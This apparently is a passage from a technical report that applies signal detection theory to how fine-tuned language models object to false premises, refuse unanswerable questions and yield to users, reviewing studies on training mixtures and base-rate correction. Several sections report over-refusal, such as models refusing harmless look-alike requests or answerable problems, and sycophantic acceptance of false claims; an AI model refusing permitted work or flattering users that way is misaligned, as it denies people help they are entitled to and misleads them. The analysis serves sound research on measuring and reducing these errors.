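Ordinary data also contain false premises that the replies don't correct. The people who wrote WebGPT's training answers probably left some uncorrected in the questions from ELI5. If the training replies correct only a fraction k of the false premises of some kind, the model learns to object with probability kp, where p is the probability that the premise is false. When k is below one half, a model that always gives the more probable reply will never object to that kind of premise, even when it is certain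 that the premise is false.

### Balanced pairs and a neutral criterion

The formula predicts that a model trained on equal numbers of false and true premises should have a criterion near 0, whatever its sensitivity. This can be checked against results from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2023). Twenty annotators wrote 2,365 questions with false premises, then changed each one as little as possible to make its premise true. In one pair, the false version asks for software developed by Edison, and the true version asks for software developed by Bill Gates. The team fine-tuned nine language models on 1,187 of these pairs to classify questions as sound or faulty, and tested them on 687 others.

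Half of the test questions had false premises, so the published precision and recall determine the hit rate (H) and false-alarm rate (F). Sensitivity ranged from 0.8 for the weakest model to 2.2 for the strongest, but the criterion stayed between −0.10 and +0.15 for all nine models. These results fit the formula well, but they test it at only one base rate.

Hu and colleagues also trained models to explain what was wrong with a question. Before training, MACAW-11B, a question-answering model, objected to about 9% of the false premises and fewer than 1% of the true ones, which gives a criterion c of about +1.9. Training on just 256 pairs brought c to −0.07. But the model also began to label ordinary science questions as "tricky", on average 23.9% of them across three runs. The rate varied widely between runs.

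Replaying a few ordinary questions during training reduced false objections to ordinary questions to 1.8%. On the false-premise dataset, d′ stayed at about 1.6 and c rose only to +0.19. Assuming the evidence from ordinary questions stayed the same, the threshold for them moved by about 1.4 standard deviations, five times as far as the threshold for the paired questions. Separate offsets for each kind of question would produce this difference.

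### A smooth curve or a jump

Most experiments that vary the training mixture use unanswerable questions, which lack some information needed for an answer, and count how often the model refuses to answer. Deciding whether to refuse is similar to deciding whether to object to a user's claim, but an unanswerable question need not contain a false claim.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested the widest range of mixtures in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models on competition mathematics, replacing 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the problems with unanswerable versions. Another model wrote these versions, for example by deleting a necessary condition or making it vague. The reward was 1 for correctly solving an answerable problem or replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

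When the training mixture contained no unanswerable problems, refusing never earned a reward, and the models nearly stopped refusing. On one test of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% afterward. The next table shows how two of the other models responded to the mixture, averaged over three sets of unanswerable questions. The last column gives the offset formula's prediction for a model with a d′ of 3.1, the value that best matches the first model at 10%.

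| Unanswerable problems in training | Qwen2.5-7B refuses | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B refuses | Offset formula, d′ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 20% | about 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 80% | about 15% | 80% |
| 30% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

The formula predicts both models well at 30% and 50%. At 1% it predicts far too many refusals for both, and at 10% its prediction for the smaller model is completely wrong. A model with fixed sensitivity can't go from 15% to 90% when the offset changes by only 1.35.

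Slow early learning is a likely explanation. Training ran for about 200 steps. The instruction-tuned models often reached their final refusal rates within 50 steps, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 100 to 150, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learned to refuse only with the two mixtures that had the highest shares of unanswerable problems. More unanswerable problems give a model more chances to produce a refusal by accident and be rewarded for it. They may also make it better at spotting missing information, which would raise d′ as well as lower c. The experiment can't separate these effects, because the number of unanswerable problems rose along with their share.

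Shi and colleagues also don't report the false-objection rate, which is how often the model refuses answerable problems. They report only accuracy on those problems, which for Qwen2.5-7B fell from about 55% to 45% when the share of unanswerable problems in the training mixture rose from 0% to 50%. Some of that drop could be wrong answers, since the model had practiced on half as many answerable problems. But the model could also have refused problems it would have gotten wrong anyway, which wouldn't lower accuracy. With a hit rate of 95%, a false-objection rate of 10% would give a d′ of 2.9 and a c of −0.2. A rate of 55%, the highest possible with 45% accuracy, would give a d′ of 1.5 and a c of −0.9.

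The reward encourages refusals on hard problems. If a problem is unanswerable with probability p, and the model would solve it with probability s if it were answerable, attempting it earns (1 − p)s on average and refusing earns p. The model should therefore refuse when the odds that the problem is unanswerable exceed s. For example, when 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model solves one in ten answerable problems of a given kind, it does best to refuse such a problem even if the evidence mildly favors its being answerable. The model may thus say "I don't know" because the problem has no answer or because it can't find the answer. Even with a solution rate of one half, the predicted refusal rate for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at the 10% mixture is still 78%, so this effect does not explain the jump.

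The label "unanswerable" was also sometimes wrong. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the altered problems, about 13% failed their review. So some of the training probably rewarded models for refusing problems they could have solved.

Refusals also spread beyond mathematics. With the 10% mixture, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9% with the 0% mixture. Shi and colleagues take results like this as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. However, the test included no answerable factual questions, so it did not measure how often the models refused without cause.

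In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer a bank's customers from retrieved documents and to reply "I don't know" when the documents did not contain the answer. They varied the share of unanswerable training examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. They found that 22% worked best, and that above 26% the model refused many more questions it could have answered. The offset formula predicts only a slight increase in false refusals, from 5.5% at a 22% share to about 7.4% at 26%, assuming a d′ of 1.5.

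The 22% figure is not a general recommendation. The final training set had 17,795 refusals among 98,648 examples, which is 18%. The number of refusals is 22% of the number of other examples, which may be where the figure comes from. The team trained in two stages and put all the refusals in the second, where they made up 46% of the examples. It is unclear whether the formula should use 18% or 46%, and the resulting offsets differ by 1.4.

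The order of training made a large difference. The two-stage model refused 13.2% of the 258 test questions. When Katerenchuk and colleagues trained on all the same data at once, the model refused 46.5%, and only 39% of those refusals were right. This single-stage model made about 47 correct refusals, so the test contained at least that many unanswerable questions. The two-stage model correctly refused about 19, or at most 40% of them, so it refused less often but missed most of the unanswerable questions.

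### The same share, different results

In two experiments, models trained with the same number of refusals behaved very differently. In the first, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*DataRx*, 2026) fine-tuned a model on ordinary tasks and added 1% of safety examples, which mostly teach it not to help with harmful requests. When the safety examples were chosen at random, Llama3-8B-Instruct complied with 59% of harmful test requests on average. When they were chosen because the model's own replies fell furthest short of the safe replies, it complied with 14%.

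This is unsurprising under log loss, because when the model already gives the reply in a training example a high probability, the loss is close to zero and the example hardly changes the model. The offset formula describes where training ends up if it runs long enough, but short fine-tuning often stops earlier. These rates measure only misses, so the change could be in d′, c or both.

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) kept the prompts and the number of refusals (302 of 2,079 examples) the same across three training sets and varied the content of the other 1,777 replies. They used test questions to find which facts in those replies the model already knew, then kept only unknown facts, equal numbers of known and unknown facts, or only known facts. When asked for biographies of 500 people, the three resulting models refused 4, 13 and 214 times, respectively.

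The offset was identical in all three cases, so the difference must come from the other part of the formula, the likelihood ratio. If the training replies confidently state facts the model doesn't know, its ignorance doesn't indicate that it should refuse, and the ratio is close to 1. If the replies contain only facts the model knows, ignorance becomes strong evidence for refusing. The replies also grew somewhat longer as the share of known facts rose, which the team could not control.

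The same paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with the full method, Recall Rewrite, which removes unknown facts and substitutes a refusal when too little is left. Three tests pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones, and d′ and c can again be calculated from the precision and recall on these tests.

| Unanswerable questions | d′, ordinary | d′, Recall Rewrite | c, ordinary | c, Recall Rewrite |
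|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises (Hu and colleagues' dataset) | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Made-up concepts | 1.0 | 1.0 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Real questions with made-up nouns | 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.3 | −0.4 |

On questions like these, the method mostly made the model more likely to refuse. The criterion fell in every test, while average sensitivity stayed at about 1.0. Becker and colleagues conclude that the method improves refusal behavior, and it does improve their combined score of precision and recall.

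### Data with only one side

If every training premise is false, the offset is infinite. The model can reach the lowest possible loss by objecting to everything, so nothing in the data teaches it to look at the evidence. If every premise is true, the offset is infinite in the other direction, and the model can reach the lowest loss by accepting everything, again without learning to look at the evidence.

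*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) studies conversations where someone tries to change a model's answer. It compares training only on examples of resisting wrong arguments, only on examples of accepting right ones, and on both. Training only on resistance helped models hold on to right answers but ruined their ability to accept corrections, while training only on acceptance generally did the opposite. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy on a balanced test.

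A training set can be one-sided for one kind of message even if it looks balanced overall. For example, Wang and colleagues trained a model on cancer questions that all had false premises, and it disputed every true premise in the test. Safety training has the same problem. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed 20,000 ordinary requests with 1,000 harmful ones paired with refusals. Two of the three models they trained then refused more than 90% of harmful requests, but models also refused more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

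Refusals made up only 4.8% of the data. If that figure had set a shared offset for harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes, a model with this sensitivity (d′ of about 2.1) should have refused fewer than 1% of the look-alikes. But the ordinary requests seldom sounded harmful, so nearly all the training messages that did sound harmful came with a refusal. Refusals of harmful requests and look-alikes rose together. Lu and colleagues found that training on a harmful request pushed the model in nearly the same direction as training on a look-alike would have, and that this similarity hardly changed during fine-tuning.

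A few hundred training examples of objecting to false premises can therefore make a model too skeptical about one subject while leaving it trusting about everything else. To prevent this, a developer also needs to train it on ordinary requests and on true premises that resemble the false ones, as in Hu and colleagues' pairs.

### When the user's opinion carries no information

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced an influential early remedy for sycophancy. They turned labeled examples from 17 language datasets into claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. A fictional professor agreed or disagreed with each claim, and the model had to judge whether the claim was true. The program that wrote the examples chose at random whether the claim was true and, separately, whether the professor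 agreed. This balanced data therefore taught the model that the professor's opinion did not indicate whether a claim was true.

The professor was therefore as likely to endorse a false claim as a true one, so the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a model that minimizes log loss should ignore it. This is appropriate if users know nothing about the subject. But if real users are usually right, a model trained on this data will have learned to ignore useful evidence.

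Wei and colleagues also removed every claim that the model had judged wrongly when nobody gave an opinion. They reasoned, soundly, that if the model can't tell whether a claim is true, the training label looks random, and the model may learn to agree or disagree at random. In the 62-billion-parameter version of their model, behavior on the test was erratic without this filter and nearly perfect with it. But the filter also removes the cases in which an informed user would be most useful, so the model never sees an example in which it is wrong and the user is right.

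The main factual test consisted of 2,500 absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, each endorsed by a user who claimed to be a mathematics professor. Before training, the larger models rejected these sums when nobody endorsed them but accepted them when the user did. After training, they rejected nearly all of them either way. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to accept all of them.

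Wei and colleagues measured the hit rate (how often their models rejected incorrect sums) but not the false-objection rate (how often they rejected correct ones). They left out correct sums because, in early trials, the models could not reliably recognize these as correct even without a user's opinion.

They also varied the share of new data in the training mixture, with ordinary instructions making up the rest. For the larger models, 16% was enough to correct their answers on the sums, and adding more changed little unless it replaced the ordinary instructions entirely. On political and philosophical questions with no right answer, sycophancy fell more gradually, with the largest drops when new data made up more than 66% of the mixture. But the share of false claims within the new data stayed the same, so the experiment varied how strongly training taught the model to ignore the user, not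 the base rate of false premises.

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* revealed the drawback by testing models on correct hints as well as false claims. The paper compares training on Wei and colleagues' data with a prompt to think step by step and with two forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO, as used here, rewards only a correct final answer. SMART, the paper's own method, searches for varied lines of reasoning and also rewards each step that makes the model less uncertain about the right answer. The table gives the range over three models with about 7 billion parameters each.

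| Method | Answers correctly despite a user's false claim | Accepts a user's correct hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 4–9% | 61–75% |
| Fine-tuning on Wei and colleagues' data | 20–24% | 27–47% |
| GRPO | 28–37% | 36–50% |
| SMART | 43–50% | 65–80% |

When users made no false claim, the untreated models answered 48% to 57% of the questions correctly, so SMART recovered most of the accuracy lost to false claims. It did better than fine-tuning on both measures, which a change of criterion alone could not achieve. It was as willing, or nearly as willing, to accept correct hints as the step-by-step prompt, and it resisted false claims far better.

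The paper attributes the low acceptance after fine-tuning to models having become skeptical of users. The training data suggest a slightly different explanation, which is that models learned to ignore the user's opinion. The correct hints came with questions the models had already answered wrongly, so a model that ignored a hint would usually repeat its mistake. The GRPO result also shows that rewarding right answers does not always prevent this. If users in the training questions are mostly wrong, ignoring them is a good way to earn the reward.

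### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only the share of false premises and reports both d′ and c, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Shi and colleagues changed the share and the number of unanswerable problems together, and did not report false refusals. Hu and colleagues measured both errors but kept their pairs balanced. Becker and colleagues carefully controlled the number of refusals, but to study something else.

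The existing data would be enough for a good first attempt. A researcher could take 1,000 of Hu and colleagues' training pairs and use one question from each pair, choosing the false version for 5%, 20%, 50% or 80% of them. The topics, total number of examples and length of training would stay the same. For a model with a d′ of 2.2, the offset formula predicts criteria of about +1.3, +0.6, 0 and −0.6. With the 687 test pairs, the uncertainty in each criterion would be about 0.1 to 0.2, small enough to distinguish a smooth change from a jump.

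The test should use identical prompts for every version of the model, because changes to the prompt can move c. *Represented but misread* (2026) measured d′ and c for models judging whether an AI had written a text, and found that just reversing the order of the answer options moved c by 0.78 on average. It would also help to repeat the training with ordinary requests mixed in, and to test the resulting models on both the original pairs and Chen and colleagues' matched requests for recommendations. If the mixture sets one general threshold, c should move by similar amounts in both tests, after allowing for any difference in d′. If models learn a separate offset for each kind of message, c should change mostly on questions like those used in training.

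## Carrying a trained criterion to users with a different base rate

Training builds a base rate of false premises into a model's criterion, and the rate among the model's users may be different. Developers choose training examples before they know who will use the model, and its users also change over time. A short formula corrects the criterion if the only difference is how often premises are false, but it can make the model worse if the premises themselves have changed.

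### Prior shift and other changes

In a *prior shift*, also called label shift, the base rate π differs between training and use, but the evidence x that a message gives the model has the same distribution for false premises, P(x | false), and for true premises, P(x | true).

The two bell curves stay where they are, and only the number of messages under each one changes. A fixed threshold therefore keeps its hit rate H and its false-objection rate F. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove this for any fixed classifier. Their example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data 0.1% of patients have the disease, and for months it flags about that many. In January it flags 5%. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but more people have it. The true rate may well be above 5%, because the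 model still treats the disease as rare in ambiguous cases.

A baking chatbot would undergo a prior shift if it attracted more beginners who made the usual mistakes more often. Suppose instead that its users start asking more about fermentation and less about kneading. Suppose also that 10% of premises about kneading and 40% of those about fermentation are false, and that the model has learned a separate offset for each subject. If fermentation goes from half of all questions to 80%, the overall base rate rises from 25% to 34%. Nothing has changed within either subject, so the model's offsets are still right, and correcting for the higher overall rate would make it too skeptical about both. Statisticians call this kind of change a *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of messages changes but the chance that a given message contains a false premise does not.

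### What a mismatch costs

The table shows the share of premises that a model with a d′ of 1.5 misjudges when the base rate among its users differs from the one it was tuned for.

| Model | Errors when 13% of premises are false | Errors when 50% are false |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for 13% (c = 1.27) | 11.0% | 36.0% |
| Tuned for 50% (c = 0) | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Never objects | 13.0% | 50.0% |

A model trained on balanced data makes about twice as many errors as it needs to when only 13% of its users are wrong. It does worse than a model that never objects, because it contradicts 23% of the users who are right, and they are the large majority. When a model tuned for a 13% base rate is used where the rate is 50%, nearly all its errors are failures to object to users who are wrong.

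A mismatch adds fewer errors when the model discriminates better. With a d′ of 3, the balanced model would misjudge 6.7% of premises at a 13% base rate, compared with 3.9% at the best criterion.

These figures count both kinds of error equally. A developer who thinks misses are much worse may have chosen the neutral criterion deliberately.

The neutral criterion also has the same error rate at every base rate. The criterion tuned for 13% makes fewer errors than the neutral one when less than about 30% of premises are false, and more errors above that. A developer who knows nothing about the users could therefore choose the neutral criterion as a safeguard. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) mentions this choice as a way to avoid estimating the base rate. When 13% of premises are false, the neutral criterion makes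 almost 12 more errors per 100 messages than the tuned one.

### Correcting for a known base rate

The log-odds that a model assigns to a premise being false include an offset from the training base rate. The repair is to subtract that offset and add the one for the new base rate:

new log-odds = old log-odds − ln[π(training) / (1 − π(training))] + ln[π(use) / (1 − π(use))]

For a model trained at 50% and used at 13%, the first offset is 0 and the second is −1.90. Suppose the model rates a premise as 80% likely to be false, which is a log-odds of 1.39. The correction lowers this to −0.51, or a probability of 37%, so the model should accept the premise. It should object only when its uncorrected probability is above 87%. With a d′ of 1.5, the correction raises the criterion by the required 1.90/1.5 = 1.27.

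Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula for two categories, and Saerens and colleagues give one for any number of categories. Neither formula requires knowing the two bell curves, because dividing the old odds by the old base-rate odds gives the likelihood ratio, which a prior shift does not change. Elkan also suggests that developers who don't yet know the base rate train on balanced data and correct the probabilities later.

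The formula assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate under training conditions. If an overconfident model's log-odds are twice as large as they should be, subtracting 1.90 moves the threshold only half as far as needed. The model then gets 13.1% of premises wrong, which is much better than 22.7% but no better than never objecting.

The alternative to correcting the model's probabilities is to retrain it on rebalanced data. Elkan derives how many examples to add, and reducing the share of false premises from 50% to 13% requires 6.7 times as many true premises. Elkan prefers to correct the probabilities, arguing that rebalancing has little effect on classifiers built with standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. Fine-tuned language models respond much more strongly to their training mixture, so that argument may not apply to them.

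### Estimating the new base rate without labels

A developer who doesn't know the users' base rate can estimate it from how often the model objects. Let r be the share of all messages to which it objects. Some of these objections are hits and the rest are false objections:

r = πH + (1 − π)F

Solving for π gives

π = (r − F) / (H − F)

The developer measures H and F once, on labeled examples, and then needs only to count objections. Suppose a model has an H of 0.773 and an F of 0.227 and objects to 29.8% of users' messages. The estimated share of false premises is (0.298 − 0.227) / (0.773 − 0.227) = 0.071 / 0.546, or 13%. Using the objection rate itself as the estimate would have given 30%.

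Lipton and colleagues develop this method for any number of categories and also use it to detect a shift in the base rate. On a balanced test, the same model would object to 50% of messages. If H and F are unchanged, a fall to 29.8% must come from a change in the base rate.

Epidemiologists know the formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to infer how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for correcting the scores that language models give when they grade other models' answers.

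#### Errors in H and F

The next table keeps r at 0.298 and shows how the estimate changes if the developer has measured H or F slightly wrong. The first row gives the true values.

| H used | F used | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.773 | 0.227 | 13% |
| 0.850 | 0.227 | 11% |
| 0.700 | 0.227 | 15% |
| 0.773 | 0.200 | 17% |
| 0.773 | 0.250 | 9% |
| 0.773 | 0.300 | below 0% |

At this base rate, a small error in F distorts the estimate almost seven times as much as an equal error in H, because most messages contain true premises.

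Measuring F precisely takes many labels. If the developer measures H and F on 200 false and 200 true premises, then counts objections in 10,000 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 4% to 22%. Labeling 400 randomly chosen user messages instead would narrow it to 10% to 16%. The formula therefore saves effort mainly when H and F are already well known, or when the developer wants to track the base rate for months without labeling more messages.

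A rough estimate of the base rate is often good enough. If the developer sets the criterion for a rate of 9% or 17% when the true rate is 13%, the model misjudges 11.2% of premises instead of 11.0%. At the ends of the wide interval, 4% and 22%, it misjudges about 12%.

The danger is greater when H and F are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. When Gemini 3 Flash first decided whether a cancer question contained a false premise and then answered, it objected to 92% of the false premises and 95% of the true ones. At these rates, the formula gives a base rate of 0% when r is 95% and 33% when r is 94%.

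Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured H, the share of right answers that a grading model accepts, and F, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. H − F differed greatly between subjects and between the models being graded. With Mistral Large as the grader, H − F in mathematics was 0.40 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5's. In biology it was 0.09 and 0.38, respectively. When H − F is 0.09, the formula multiplies an error in r by about 11. Using one set of error rates to correct both models' scores could make the better model look significantly worse.

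The estimate of F can also be based on very few errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, GPT-5.4 flagged 61 of the 70 similar ones and 3 of the 94 others, so the estimate of F was 3.2%. The paper set the corrected estimate to zero whenever GPT-5.4 flagged less than 3.2% of a larger set. But because the 3.2% is based on only three errors, the true F could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

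The formula doesn't work for a model that never objects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an automated judge that caught roughly a fifth of the problems in conversations with transaction agents. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and the paper points out that no reweighting could then recover the true rate of problems. The same applies to a very trusting chatbot, because it could raise no objections at almost any base rate.

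#### Using probabilities instead of objections

Counting objections throws away information about how sure the model was. Saerens and colleagues use that information in a procedure based on the expectation–maximization (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the training base rate as the current guess.
2. Correct the model's probability for every message as if that guess were right.
3. Average the corrected probabilities, and make this average the new guess.
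4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

When a model with a d′ of 1.5 is trained at a base rate of 50% and used where the rate is 13%, the first average is about 36%. If the model's probabilities are accurate and there are enough messages, later rounds bring the guess down to about 13%.

Saerens and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two categories. They trained small neural networks on 500 examples of each category, then applied the networks to sets of 1,000 examples in which one category made up 10%. EM estimated that category's share at 14.7% on average, and the method based on H and F estimated it at 18.1%. Without correction, the networks were right 90.1% of the time, hardly better than always guessing the larger category. Accuracy rose to 93.6% with the EM estimate, close to the 94.0% reached with the true share.

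The result for H and F was probably poor because the researchers measured these rates on the networks' training examples, where the networks probably made very few errors. A classifier that is right about 90% of the time in both categories would flag 18% of such a test set, so the formula seems to have corrected almost nothing. Measuring H and F on examples held back from training should avoid this problem.

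Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) report in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* that, in earlier comparisons, EM did best when the model's probabilities were first recalibrated. Their own method, which starts from the model's most confident predictions and needs weaker calibration, did better than EM on two datasets of small images. In *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, Hu and Barria (2025) update the estimate after every new example, which would suit a chatbot whose base rate changes during a news event. They show that faster adaptation makes the estimate less precise.

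### Recent tests

*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, October 2026) tested a label-free correction on typed decision models. The user gives such a model a list of options, and the model returns a probability for each one rather than writing text.

Jev, the commercial model in the study, had not been trained on the test tasks, so it had no training base rate to subtract. The researchers instead used its *implicit prior*, the average probability it gave each category on a separate set of examples. They then resampled five datasets to change the share of each category, and applied EM.

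The correction reduced Jev's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. It had no clear effect on the other three datasets, where Jev was already better calibrated. On hate speech, where most of the error existed before the shift, the correction only lowered the error from about 27% to 25%, while a method that also used labeled examples lowered it to 7%.

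Starting EM from the true category shares made calibration on those two datasets worse than applying no correction. For example, Jev behaved as if 41% of the financial sentences were neutral, when the true share was about 60%. A developer correcting a chatbot should therefore subtract the base rate the model acts on, which may differ from the one in its training data. Jev also gave the right option a probability of exactly zero in 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the dataset, and changing the base rate cannot raise those probabilities.

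Another October 2026 study shows how a shift between training and test data can make one model look better than another when only their thresholds differ. In *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026) used language models to suggest how much weight a simple prediction model should give each medical measurement. On one dataset, they trained models to predict diabetes in patients aged 29 or younger, 21% of whom developed it, and tested them on older patients, 49.5% of whom did.

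With a threshold of 50%, the model with the suggestions beat an ordinary one by 0.089 on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The researchers then used only the younger patients to choose a threshold for each model, and got 25% for both. The ordinary model's score rose from 0.56 to 0.72, and the advantage disappeared. The suggestions had raised the predicted probabilities, which helped at a fixed threshold because more of the new patients were ill. The suggestions also improved the probabilities somewhat, but the gain in F1 came from the choice of threshold.

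Tests of chatbots can mislead in the same way. Suppose a remedy for sycophancy lowers a model's criterion from 1.27 to 0 and leaves its d′ at 1.5. Errors would fall from 36% to 22.7% on a balanced benchmark, but rise from 11% to 22.7% among users with a 13% base rate.

### When the premises themselves change

Iqbal and colleagues created their shift by resampling labeled data, and Saerens's team chose how much of each category to put in its artificial test sets. Both methods guarantee that the kinds of examples within each category stay the same. With real users, those examples could also change, in several ways.

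#### Synthetic falsehoods

Developers often use programs to generate false premises, which can contain clues that real mistakes lack. A program that swaps names at random, for example, might pair people from different centuries. Suppose these clues give the model a d′ of 3 on its balanced training data, but d′ falls to 1.5 with real users. After correcting for a base rate of 13%, the developer would expect 39 errors per 1,000 messages but get about 110.

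Moving the criterion further would hardly help, since 110 is already about the best that a model with a d′ of 1.5 can do. If the model had learned only the clues, its d′ with real users would be 0, and at this base rate it should never object. The label-free estimate would also be wrong, because it relies on the high H from the synthetic examples. Before any correction, it would put the base rate at 6.5%, half the true figure.

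#### Surprising news

True premises about events after the training data ends, such as the capture of Maduro, can look false to a model. If the evidence on such premises centers at 2.5 on the line, further right than the typical false premise at 1.5, the model tuned for a 13% base rate objects to 68% of them. If they make up 5% of true premises, its overall F rises from 2.2% to 5.5%.

The label-free formula would count the extra objections as errors by users, so it would estimate a base rate of 23% and make the model more skeptical, even though the users reporting the news were right. Raising the threshold for all messages would not work either, because a threshold that accepted 90% of the surprising reports would catch only 1% of false premises. Raising it only for recent events would reduce false objections but let more hoaxes through, so the model needs newer information.

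#### Specialist fields

When a chatbot moves into medicine or law, the base rate and both curves may change together. In the simplest case, unfamiliar terms make every premise look more doubtful by the same amount. Both curves then move right, d′ stays the same, and raising the threshold by that amount fully corrects the model.

The developer needs labeled examples from the new field to discover this. If both curves moved by half a standard deviation, the label-free formula would estimate a base rate of 44% for the balanced model when the true rate is 13%. Correcting for 44% would raise the threshold by about 0.16, but it should rise by about 1.77 (0.5 for the moved curves and 1.27 for the lower base rate).

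If the model knows less about the field, d′ falls as well. Suppose the model tuned for 13% false premises enters a field where a quarter are false and d′ is 0.8. Moving to the best criterion lowers its error rate only from 23.8% to 23.7%, and never objecting gives 25%. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false objection, the best criterion is −2.4 and the model objects to 98% of true premises, which is little different from attaching the same warning to every answer.

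#### Mixed populations

An average base rate can include groups with very different rates. Suppose a quarter of users are beginners whose premises are false 40% of the time, and the rest are experienced users whose premises are false 4% of the time. The average is 13%. If d′ is 1.5 for both groups, the best single criterion produces 110 errors per 1,000 messages. Separate criteria, 0.27 for beginners and 2.12 for experienced users, reduce this to 84.

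Moving the criterion does help here if the model can tell which group a message belongs to. Grouping messages by subject or kind of claim would avoid some of the unfairness of guessing who the user is. The developer also needs to measure H, F and r separately for each group, because the overall objection rate could stay the same even if beginners started asking about subtler matters while experienced users became more careless.

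*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* addresses a version of this problem in which the groups are unlabeled. It treats each category as a mixture of hidden subcategories and uses unlabeled data to estimate how their shares have changed. This can account for some apparent changes in what false premises are like, such as a larger share of subtle ones, but not for a kind of falsehood that was absent from the training data.

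#### Users who respond to the model

Objections change what users write next. Suppose everyone whose false premise the balanced model catches stops making that claim, while everyone else sends the same message again. The base rate drops from 13% to 3.3%, and the remaining false premises are the ones the model misses. The model's objection rate falls slightly below F, so the formula gives a negative base rate, and the developer might conclude that no false premises are left.

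Users can also respond in ways that make the model's task harder. People who want it to accept a false claim may learn which wording works, and people whose true claims it keeps disputing may leave. But if the model is very trusting, users could keep repeating mistakes it hasn't challenged.

Moving the criterion can help in these cases, but the best setting depends on how users will react to it. If skepticism makes users more careful, the base rate falls, the formula gives a more trusting setting, and users become careless again. A developer who repeatedly adjusts to last month's base rate may therefore alternate between two settings. It would be better to give groups of users different criteria, wait for their behavior to settle, and then compare the errors in each group.

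### Why free-text replies have no log-odds to adjust

A typed decision model returns a probability for "false premise", so a developer can add the correction directly to its log-odds. A chatbot instead returns probabilities for the next word. Its probability of objecting is the total probability of all the replies that object, and there are too many of these to list, from one that opens with "Actually, no" to one that politely corrects the user in the fourth paragraph. Making the word "actually" less likely would mostly change how the model phrases its objections.

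One workaround is to generate several replies to the same message and count the objections. If 8 of 20 replies object, the estimated probability of an objection is 40%. Subtracting 1.90 from the log-odds lowers it to about 9%, so the system should send one of the replies that accept the premise. This method requires many times the computation of a single reply and a reliable way to recognize objections. The estimate is also imprecise when objections are rare. If 3 of 100 replies object, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%.

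Counting replies also assumes that the share of replies in which a model objects roughly matches the probability it assigns to the premise being false, which may not hold after reinforcement learning. A model that assigns a 60% probability to a premise being false may then object in nearly every reply. The count would be close to 100%, and subtracting 1.90 from its log-odds would still favor objecting, although the model should accept the premise at the new base rate.

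A developer could instead ask the model a separate question, "Is this premise false?", and read the probabilities of "yes" and "no". These probabilities are easy to adjust, but they may reflect a different criterion from the one the model uses in conversation, as Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on cancer premises did. The developer would have to estimate the base rate implied by the yes-or-no answers, correct for it, and then make sure the chatbot's reply follows the verdict.

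## What moves the criterion after training

A developer who can't adjust a chatbot's log-odds directly can still move its criterion, c. The developer can use the prompt to state how often users are wrong or to tell the model how to treat their claims, or can run a program that changes the model's internal activations while it writes. Users also move the criterion, often unintentionally, by how they phrase a request. Some of these changes affect only c, while others may also affect d′, the model's ability to distinguish true premises from false ones. Finding out which requires testing the model with both true and false premises.

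### Stating the base rate

The most direct way to move the criterion is to state the base rate in the prompt, for example "About 13% of users' premises are false." Jochen Laubrock's *Represented but misread* tested the equivalent for a different judgment, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 20% or 80%. The study used six open-weight models, each before and after the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

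Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% made the models more likely to answer "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the criterion (c) could not move. On average, c shifted by 1.19, while sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 in no consistent direction. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough to measure both properly, c shifted reliably every time and d′ only three times.

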